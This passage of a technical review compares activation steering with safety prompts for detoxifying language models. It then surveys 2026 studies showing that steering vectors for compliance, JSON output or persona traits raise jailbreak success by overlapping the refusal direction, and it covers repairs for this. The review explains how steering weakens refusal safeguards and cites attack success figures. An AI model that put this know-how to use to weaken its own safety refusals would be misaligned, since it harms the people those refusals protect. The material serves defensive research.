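### Base models and chat models

Much of this evidence comes from base models, including OPT, GPT-2 and the version of Gemma-2-2B that Goyal and colleagues used in their main experiments. The models in the study of scaled vectors appear to be base models too. Wang and colleagues used mainly instruction-tuned models, and Fereidouni and colleagues used chat models.

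Goyal and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder built for the base version of Gemma-2-2B also works on the chat version, which had a toxicity score of 0.31 without steering. Constant steering lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.13 at layer 10 and by 0.06 to 0.19 at layer 20. The best result, about 0.12, was close to the base model's 0.11. In a small set of answers that the researchers read, the steered chat model could still explain the history of a swear word and why racial slurs cause harm, though it sometimes censored the words.

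Like refusal steering, the other methods need new vectors for each model. Most of the tests have models finish sentences or short passages, whereas chat models usually answer questions and hold conversations. None of these experiments measures how well steering prevents insults over a long conversation.

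## Safety prompts and steering tested on the same toxicity tasks

The tests of Activation Addition used a safety-prompt score from another paper with different settings. Four newer studies test steering and safety prompts on the same models and texts. Three of them use models that are, or probably are, base models, and in those three, steering usually removes more toxicity than the prompt. General benchmarks of text control, which use chat models, mostly favour prompting.

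### LinEAS: making toxic activations resemble harmless ones

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, introduce LinEAS, which learns from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. At each chosen layer, it rescales and shifts every number in the activation:

h′ = ω ⊙ h + b

Training sets the vectors ω and b. If every entry of ω were 1, this would be ordinary steering with the vector b.

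The objective is to make the activations for toxic sentences look, as a group, like those for non-toxic ones. The toxic sentences run through the steered model and the non-toxic ones through the original. In each dimension, the method sorts both sets of values from lowest to highest and measures the distance

Δ = (1/n) Σ (u_i − v_i)²

where n is the number of sentences in each set, and u_i and v_i are the i-th lowest toxic and non-toxic values. Suppose the toxic values are 3 and 1 and the non-toxic ones are 1 and 0. Sorting gives (1, 3) and (0, 1), so the distance is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. Subtracting 1.5 from both toxic values would reduce it to 0.25. Halving them and then subtracting 0.5 would turn them into 0 and 1, and the distance would be zero. Rescaling can therefore match the spread of the values as well as their average, which a fixed vector can't do.

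LinEAS minimises the sum of these distances over all dimensions and all steered layers. It fits the changes to all these layers together, so it accounts for how a change at one layer affects later ones. Lin-AcT, an older method, makes the same kind of change but fits it one layer at a time.

A developer can add a penalty so that steering changes fewer numbers. On Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of the numbers reduced toxicity as much as changing all of them, and harmed perplexity and MMLU scores less. The results below are without the penalty.

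### LinEAS against a one-line prompt

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the safety prompt "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on TET, a set of 2,546 prompts written to provoke toxic answers. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier marked as toxic. The fixed vector, added at the middle layer, is the average difference between the same two groups of sentences.

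| Test | Model | No defence | Prompt | Fixed vector | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 4.07 | 2.86 | 1.07 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.93 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 4.20 | 4.72 | 2.30 |
| | Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 6.80 | 4.00 | 1.88 |
| TET | Qwen-1.5B | 23.09 | 21.02 | 23.33 | 12.70 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 13.39 | 12.32 | 14.04 | 4.02 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 18.62 | 15.69 | 19.07 | 12.09 |
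| | Qwen-7B | 25.16 | 21.22 | 22.32 | 15.39 |

LinEAS cut Gemma's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts 5.5-fold, while perplexity on Wikipedia sentences rose from 14.79 to 15.46 and MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. It did slightly better on the same test than reinforcement learning with the test's own toxicity classifier as the reward, which reduced toxicity to 0.83%. Training LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 5,940 for reinforcement learning. Perplexity on Wikipedia text again does not show whether the continuations of toxic prompts stayed coherent.

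Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that prompting is ineffective on these models. This is right for RealToxicityPrompts, where the instruction clearly backfired on Qwen-7B. On TET, however, the instruction lowered toxicity on all four models, by 8% to 16%, and beat the fixed vector each time. When the researchers added such vectors at every layer, toxicity fell a lot, but the models lost much of their ability, and DeepSeek's perplexity passed 1,000. The study therefore shows an advantage for LinEAS and a few similar methods, not for steering in general.

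The prompt was a weak baseline because the researchers tried only one wording, whereas they compared different layers for LinEAS and the closest competing methods and reported the best overall choice for each.

### Two ways to choose which tokens to steer

Eshraghi and colleagues used a much stronger prompt and steered only some of the tokens. They set a budget, the share of tokens they could steer, and compared methods of choosing those tokens. Every method subtracts the same vector at the same strength. The vector comes from ten sparse autoencoder features that are more active in toxic text than in neutral text.

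Their first method is Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP). It computes a score for each token,

s = h · u

where u has length 1 and points away from toxicity. CFP steers the token if the score is at or below a threshold, which the developer tunes in advance to meet the budget. If five tokens score 2.0, 0.5, 1.4, −0.3 and 1.1, a threshold of 0.8 steers the second and the fourth, a budget of 40%.

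CFP looks at each token alone, so it treats a brief dip in the score like one that belongs to a long slide towards toxic text. The second method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), keeps a memory. It first rescales the score to standard deviations above or below its usual value, ŝ, and measures how far this falls short of a target s*:

e_t = s* − ŝ_t

It then updates a running average of the shortfalls and sets the probability of steering the current token:

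ē_t = 0.8ē_{t−1} + 0.2e_t

p_t = p₀ + e_t + 0.2ē_t, kept between 0 and 1

The developer tunes p₀ to meet the budget. Suppose p₀ is 0 and the current shortfall is 0.3. If the earlier tokens were on target, the running average becomes 0.06 and the probability is about 31%. If the running average was previously 1, it becomes 0.86 and the probability is about 47%.

Each push also affects later scores, so a badly tuned rule could swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS settles down if the weights on the current shortfall and on the memory are small enough. The proof assumes that the score responds linearly to steering, which is only roughly true of real models.

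Most of the benefit comes from using the current shortfall to choose which tokens to steer. With half of Gemma-2-2B's tokens steered, choosing them at random lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Using the current shortfall alone lowered it by 0.21, the memory alone by 0.15, and both together by 0.24. Perplexity was 8.4 without steering, 8.6 with the full method and 9.8 with random choice.

### CFP and CLABS against a long safety prompt

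The prompt in this study is well over 100 words long. It describes the model as "safety-first", bans a long list of offensive content, and tells the model to redirect the text if the input is toxic. Eshraghi and colleagues started with simple commands, then tried structured rules, and kept the version that gave the lowest toxicity on separate texts while keeping the output coherent.

The tests used the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on RealToxicityPrompts. CFP and CLABS both reduced toxicity more than the safety prompt did once the budget was above the minimum. One input was a profane complaint about an online gaming community. The model with the safety prompt kept swearing, while the model with CLABS continued the complaint in clean language.

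To see how much each defence worsens answers in ordinary use, the researchers also gave the models 200 AlpacaEval instructions. Two judges compared each answer with the undefended model's. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Defence | Preferred by GPT-5-mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.0 |
| Safety prompt | 42.4% | 46.3% | 23.5 |
| Steering every token | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
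| Steering a random half | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| CFP, half the tokens | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| CLABS, half the tokens | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

The prompt and full steering made the answers worse by about the same amount. Full steering made the prose less fluent, while the prompted answers were as fluent as before but often less relevant. For example, when asked how US states got their names, the prompted model replied that it wasn't sure why the user thought the name of a state was important. Results on Llama were similar, with GPT-5-mini choosing the prompted answer 44.3% of the time and the CLABS answer 56.3% of the time.

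It is not clear why CFP or CLABS should improve on the undefended model's answers. Those answers set a low standard, because base models are not trained to answer questions. When asked how to become an author, the undefended Gemma wrote as someone who wanted to know the same thing.

The safety prompt's long list of bans may itself have hurt the answers. In a parallel test, GPT-5-mini preferred Gemma's answers 50.3% of the time with a short prompt to express fear, and 44.6% of the time with CLABS steering towards fear at half the tokens. Both prompts include a request to continue the text, so that request alone can't explain the drop with the safety prompt. The safety prompt was selected for low toxicity, and apparently not for good answers to ordinary questions.

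### Models that have read more toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether a model is easier to detoxify if it has seen more toxic text in training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small base model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then used 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, which covers remarks about 13 demographic groups, to compare a safety prompt with steering.

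The two-sentence prompt asked for output that is "respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". The steering method shifted the outputs of 30 of the model's 384 attention heads. The table gives Perspective API scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper reports cross-entropy loss on web text, converted here to perplexity.

| Training data | Defence | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
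|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

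The fairest comparison is between the prompt and weak steering, because the model's perplexity is almost the same with either. On the model with filtered data, the prompt did better on ToxiGen and weak steering did better on RealToxicityPrompts, where the prompt had almost no effect. Stronger steering did better than the prompt on both tests but made ordinary text harder for the model to predict.

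Both defences worked better on the model trained with 4chan data. The prompt cut its toxicity by 41% on ToxiGen and 46% on RealToxicityPrompts, and left it less toxic than the filtered model with the same prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity along directions it also uses for unrelated concepts, so steering against toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In support of this, simple classifiers recognised toxic text more accurately from the attention heads of a model trained with 25% 4chan data. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan data, and toxicity after steering rose again at higher percentages.

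Strong steering also reduced the success rate of GCG attacks, from 80% to 46% on the filtered model and from 82% to 38.5% on the model trained with 4chan data. Some of those attacks may have failed because the model wrote less coherently. Li and colleagues did not test the safety prompt against GCG.

### Prompting and steering combined in summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. To control each property of the summary, such as sentiment or toxicity, the researchers added a short phrase to the request, steered the model with a vector from 100 pairs of texts, or did both. The phrase against toxicity was "while avoiding any toxic or harmful language".

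This study can't show which defence reduces toxicity more, because the original summaries contained almost no toxicity. The researchers tried to increase toxicity instead, to test how well safety training prevents it. Steering alone produced toxic text only at high strengths, and that text was often abusive words repeated in a loop. A steering vector may therefore represent toxicity correctly but still fail to produce coherent toxic text from a model trained to avoid it.

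The other properties give a better comparison. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a phrase asking for a positive tone raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Prompting was better than steering at making the language more complex. Both methods worked better on larger models, but prompting improved more with size, and the two were about equal on the larger models.

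Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries. Strong steering caused repetition and made the models invent facts, such as positive events that were not in the article. Steering only the tokens that did not yet show the desired property, much as CFP does, reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

Combining steering with a prompt worked best. On Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model, moving sentiment by half a point took a steering strength of about 1.5 without a prompt, but only 0.5 with a matching one. At high strengths, the combination damaged the text more. The gain at low strength agrees with Self-Guard, which adds a vector to a reminder and stopped more jailbreaks than the reminder alone.

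### Benchmarks where prompting wins

AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. Prompting did better overall than the steering methods.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, though not toxicity. In the instruction-following task, the model has to follow a rule about form, such as writing in lowercase or using only one sentence. The prompted model is given the rule as text, while the steered model is given only the user's question, so the steering vector has to encode the rule. Each cell below gives the result with prompting, then with the best of five or six steering methods.

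| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a rule about form | 95.6%, 39.3% | 90.9%, 28.0% | 89.9%, 34.0% |
| Reduction in length of reasoning | 41.5%, 3.2% | 29.6%, 22.8% | 38.4%, 2.3% |
| Completing conversations that need tools | 9.5%, 10.5% | 4.7%, 7.0% | 1.0%, 1.2% |
| Recognising unsafe actions by an agent | 46.9%, 48.3% | 51.1%, 46.1% | 48.9%, 51.1% |

Prompting did much better than steering on the first two tasks. One rule was to end every answer with "Hope this helps!", and no steering method ever did so. On Llama, the steering method that shortened the reasoning most also reduced accuracy to 33.8%, compared with 47.2% for the prompt. Steering did slightly better at conversations with tools, leading by six out of 600 conversations on Qwen, 14 on Llama and one on Gemma. The comparison also favours steering because the best steering method was picked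 after the test.

### Why do the results differ?

The most obvious explanation is that the studies used different types of model. Chat models have learned to treat a safety prompt as an instruction, whereas base models treat it as the start of a document, and a warning about hateful language may well be followed by hateful language. The benchmarks where prompting worked better used chat models, while the studies by Eshraghi and colleagues and Li and colleagues used base models. Rodríguez and colleagues probably steered base models too, since they write "Instruct" in the name of the chat model they used as a judge but not in the names of the models they steered.

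This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of prompt cut toxicity by more than 40% in a base model trained on 4chan data. A base model can evidently use a safety prompt if its training data contain enough of what the prompt describes. The four studies also don't separate the effect of model type from that of the task. None compares the two defences on a chat model that still writes toxic text, so their results do not show that steering would beat a prompt on such a model.

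Poor prompt wording explains less of steering's advantage. On Gemma-2-2B, the one-line instruction did not help on RealToxicityPrompts, while the long, refined prompt was competitive with CFP and CLABS at the smallest budget. So better wording probably helped, but not enough to beat steering at larger budgets. Eshraghi and colleagues describe trying only commands and rules, which is too narrow a test to support their claim that a method that beats their prompt improves on what prompt engineering alone can achieve. Base models are good at continuing patterns, so a few examples of rude openings with polite continuations might have worked better, as example refusals did against some jailbreaks.

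Whether prompting or steering works better also depends on the behaviour. A prompt can specify a closing sentence exactly, while a fixed steering vector gives every token the same general push. Toxicity is more like a tone that runs through the whole text, so a general push suits it better. Braun and colleagues similarly recommend steering for broad properties such as style and sentiment, and prompting for specific instructions.

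One experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues tests this explanation separately from the type of model. They had Gemma-2-2B continue a story and include two given concepts, such as fishing and an elephant. Both concepts appeared in 17% of the stories with a prompt and 19% with LinEAS. The prompt was therefore nearly as good as LinEAS at adding specific content, even though a prompt had failed to reduce the same model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

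## How steering for one purpose can weaken safety elsewhere

Developers also steer models for purposes unrelated to jailbreaks, such as making them follow a format or take on a trait. Several studies from 2026 found that such steering can make jailbreaks more successful. One likely reason is that the steering vector points partly against the refusal direction.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

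Let r be a refusal direction of length 1. An activation's position along it is the dot product r · h, and steering with a vector v changes that position to

r · (h + αv) = r · h + α(r · v)

If r · v is negative, steering moves every prompt away from refusal, whatever the developer made the vector for. Suppose r = (1, 0), v = (−0.6, 0.8) and α = 2. The dot product is −0.6, so each prompt's position along r falls by 1.2. For the table, suppose also that the model refuses a prompt when its position is above 2.

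| Request | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 4.0, refuses | 2.8, refuses |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 2.5, refuses | 1.3, answers |
| Harmless but sensitive | 2.2, refuses | 1.0, answers |
| Ordinary | 0.0, answers | −1.2, answers |

The jailbreak succeeds because it had already brought the request close to the refusal threshold, and the vector moves it past. A developer who tested this vector only on plain requests would see fewer needless refusals and no loss of safety.

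Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested for this effect in six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their vectors represented traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They built each vector by giving a model multiple-choice questions with either the answer that shows the trait or the opposite answer, and averaging the difference in activations at the answer letter. They steered the models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave them 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates.

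On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak template, steering for some traits raised it by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

A vector's subject did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy unsurprisingly made attacks more successful in general, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or towards opposing LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering towards opposing LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

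The cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, the researchers calculated how quickly attack success changed as steering strength increased. Under the template with the clearest results, cosine similarity accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in this rate between vectors in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

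The relationship was also steeper in larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, a vector with a cosine similarity 0.1 lower raised attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength, compared with about 4 points on Llama-2-7B. Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But they did not scale the vectors to a common length, so a strength of 1 may steer one model harder than another. The average change in attack success under this template was also smaller on the 32B model (12.7 points) than on the 14B (20.6 points).

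### Steering for compliance and for JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a developer might want to use. The first makes a model more compliant. They built it from 100 harmless instructions by contrasting a refusing start to the answer with a compliant one. The second makes a model answer in JSON, a text format that other software can read. It is the average difference between the activations for 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON.

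Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B, from 9% to 6% on Llama-2-7B and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3-8B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The compliance and JSON vectors also weakened safety on all three models, even without a jailbreak. On HarmBench's plainly worded requests, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, a large loss of safety in exchange for eliminating two needless refusals in 100. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

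The next table shows Llama-2's results under three automated attacks. The researchers ran CoP on all 400 HarmBench requests, but PAIR and TAP on only 50.

| Attack | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The attacker in these tests could only send messages and read the answers. The increases for CoP are convincingly large, but the JSON vector gave PAIR only two extra successes. On another set of harmful requests, the JSON vector lowered Llama-3's refusal rate by only 2 or 3 points, depending on the judge.

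### A change in the first words

A model usually goes on to refuse after opening with an apology, and to help after opening with agreement. A vector that makes an opening apology less likely can therefore change the whole answer. This could explain the JSON result, since a JSON answer normally starts with a bracket rather than an apology.

To test this idea, Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities at each token of 125 harmful answers written by another model. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. This comparison measures only the size of the difference, so it doesn't prove that steering moved the models towards compliance. Their example answers do show such a change, with steered models opening in agreement or with JSON where the original models refused.

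The researchers also found signs that steering makes the model represent harmful prompts more like harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of activations near the end of Llama-3, about 60% of the harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side when either vector was applied. But the plotting method distorts distances, and they treat the plot only as an illustration.

### Fewer needless refusals, more successful jailbreaks

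Using steering to reduce over-refusal is particularly risky because the developer is deliberately trying to reduce some refusals. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), tested whether a model can become more willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous while still refusing harmful ones. They compared five ways of building the steering vector on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, every method also used harmful requests as examples of what the model should still refuse.

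The table gives results for partial orthogonalisation, which refines the vector as Surgical does, to protect justified refusals. Attack success here is 100% minus the paper's safety score. The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless sensitive questions answered | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 3% → 6% | 45% → 70% |
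| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 12% → 7% | 40% → 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 5% → 4% | 8% → 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 8% → 4% | 40% → 50% |

After steering, jailbreaks succeeded more often on all four models, although plain harmful requests succeeded less often on three of them. Jailbreaks also succeeded more often with the other methods. With a difference-in-means vector, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose to 73%. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and fluency mostly stayed about the same, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem.

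Goyal and Daumé found that jailbroken requests produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Steering a model towards answering harmless requests therefore also affects how it responds to jailbroken ones.

The way they chose the steering strength may also have contributed. They picked the value that best separated harmless questions from plain harmful requests, without testing it on jailbreaks. AdaSteer, which was tuned using jailbreaks, reduced both over-refusal and attack success on Llama and Gemma. Goyal and Daumé warn that such tuning may not protect against new kinds of attack.

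### Effects on other behaviour

Steering can change more than refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They steered the models to hallucinate less (make fewer false or unsupported statements), to show less bias, or to refuse less. The last of these was a test of how easily safety training fails. They summarise side effects as

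entanglement = √(average of squared changes on the other datasets)

If two other scores change by +3 and −4 points, the entanglement is √((9 + 16) / 2), or about 3.5 points. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement raises the entanglement as much as a drop of the same size.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable, with scores worsening by up to 76 points. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26 points. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25 points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning scores changed little.

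Some side effects were beneficial. Suppressing refusal in Llama and Qwen made the models less likely to alter a user's opinion while rewording it. Applying steering only to selected prompts, as CAST does, often reduced side effects without making the steering less effective. This selective approach worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold.

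Siu and colleagues did not test steering in the opposite direction, towards refusing harmful requests, because they argue that it makes models refuse everything and that attack success was already below 5%. But that figure comes from plain requests, and jailbreaks leave far more room for improvement. AlphaSteer also shows that steering towards refusal can be selective. The benchmark therefore does not show whether such defences affect sycophancy, honesty or political answers.

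### Removing the refusal component

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, a developer could remove it from the vector before steering:

v′ = v − (r · v)r

In the earlier example, (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), which no longer moves the activation along r. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues did this to all their vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. On Qwen2.5-14B under one template, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

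The improvement is surprisingly small, given how well the overlap predicted which vectors were dangerous. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also convert the remaining steering into an effect that weakens refusal. Cosine similarity may therefore be a good warning sign without being the main cause of the damage.

Xiong and colleagues instead rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. On Llama-3, attack success for plain harmful requests was 4% without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. Under the CoP attack, the rates were 73%, 93% and 76%. But Llama-3 refused only 2% of the harmless prompts without steering, so this test can't show whether the new vector would still reduce over-refusal in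 a more cautious model.

### Learning which part to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a direction b to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (b · v)b

They then scale v′ back to the original vector's length. They train b to minimise a safety loss, subject to two limits. The steered model must still show the intended trait about as strongly, and it must not refuse more harmless requests than the unsteered model.

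The safety loss compares the probabilities of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", at the first four tokens of an answer:

Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) is the unsteered model's probability for the word s, and q(s) is the steered model's. Suppose the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8. The word adds about 0.55 to the loss if steering lowers this probability to 0.4, and subtracts about 0.09 if steering raises it to 0.9. Training can therefore make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before steering.

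To enforce the limits, the method minimises

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_refusal − ε₂)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits on losing the intended effect and on extra needless refusals. Whenever the vector breaks a limit, the corresponding λ grows, which makes that term count for more. When it is within the limit, λ shrinks. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for each vector on the two smaller models.

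Li and Kasneci tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate at a steering strength of 1.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
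| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The learned direction removed nearly all the added risk, and the Qwen models became safer than they were without steering. Across all strengths and attacks tested, average attack success was never more than 4.6 points above the unsteered level. The average effect on the intended trait was 105% of the original for Qwen2.5-7B, 113% for Llama and 88% for Qwen2.5-14B.

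Both limits were necessary. In a test with the corrigibility vector on Llama, needless refusals rose by 13 points without the limit on refusals and by 50 points without either limit.

Safety may be harder to separate from the intended effect when that effect is to reduce over-refusal. The original self-awareness vector lowered Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest by 4.4 points, but the repaired vector lowered it by only 0.2 points. The smaller reduction did not matter for a vector meant to change self-awareness, but it would defeat the purpose of the vectors that Goyal and Daumé studied.

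A developer also has to repeat the training for each vector, because the learned directions for different traits on the same model were similar but not identical. A shared correction was only partly effective. When the researchers removed the average of three learned directions from a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B, the vector still raised attack success by 4.7 points, down from 10.6.

### The effect of a model's training

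The same steering can affect models differently depending on how they were trained. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They used three methods: example answers, example answers with written reasoning, and preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then steered each model along its refusal direction.

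The training method affected how much steering helped. At the same strength, steering Gemma towards refusal cut attack success by 18.8 points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 points after training with plain examples. The effect on general knowledge depended more on the underlying model. Gemma's MMLU scores stayed fairly stable, while Llama's fell from 28.5–35.5% to 0–4% at a strength of 10. Guessing would score about 25%, so Llama had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

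Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found a case where steering away from refusal did less harm than Goyal and Daumé's results would suggest. After preference optimisation, Gemma refused 31.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. Steering reduced this to 20.4% with only a marginal increase in attack success. This version of Gemma was unusually resistant before steering, when only 3.4% of 2,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded, which may explain why steering did so little harm. The study tested only the refusal direction, but its results are a reason to retest any vector after retraining a model. Xiong and colleagues likewise recommend repeating jailbreak tests whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change.

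### Do safety prompts have similar side effects?

*SteeringSafety* measures how steering affects sycophancy, hallucination and political answers, but none of these six studies does the same for safety prompts. Self-Reminder did have a small effect on ChatGPT's judgements about whether sentences agree, which shows that a safety prompt can change behaviour unrelated to harmful requests.

The studies also don't compare steering with written instructions for the same purpose. Prompts change activations too, so an instruction about format or tone could also make a model less likely to refuse. Testing the same jailbreaks with the JSON vector and with a written request for JSON would help show whether the added risk comes from steering or from the format.
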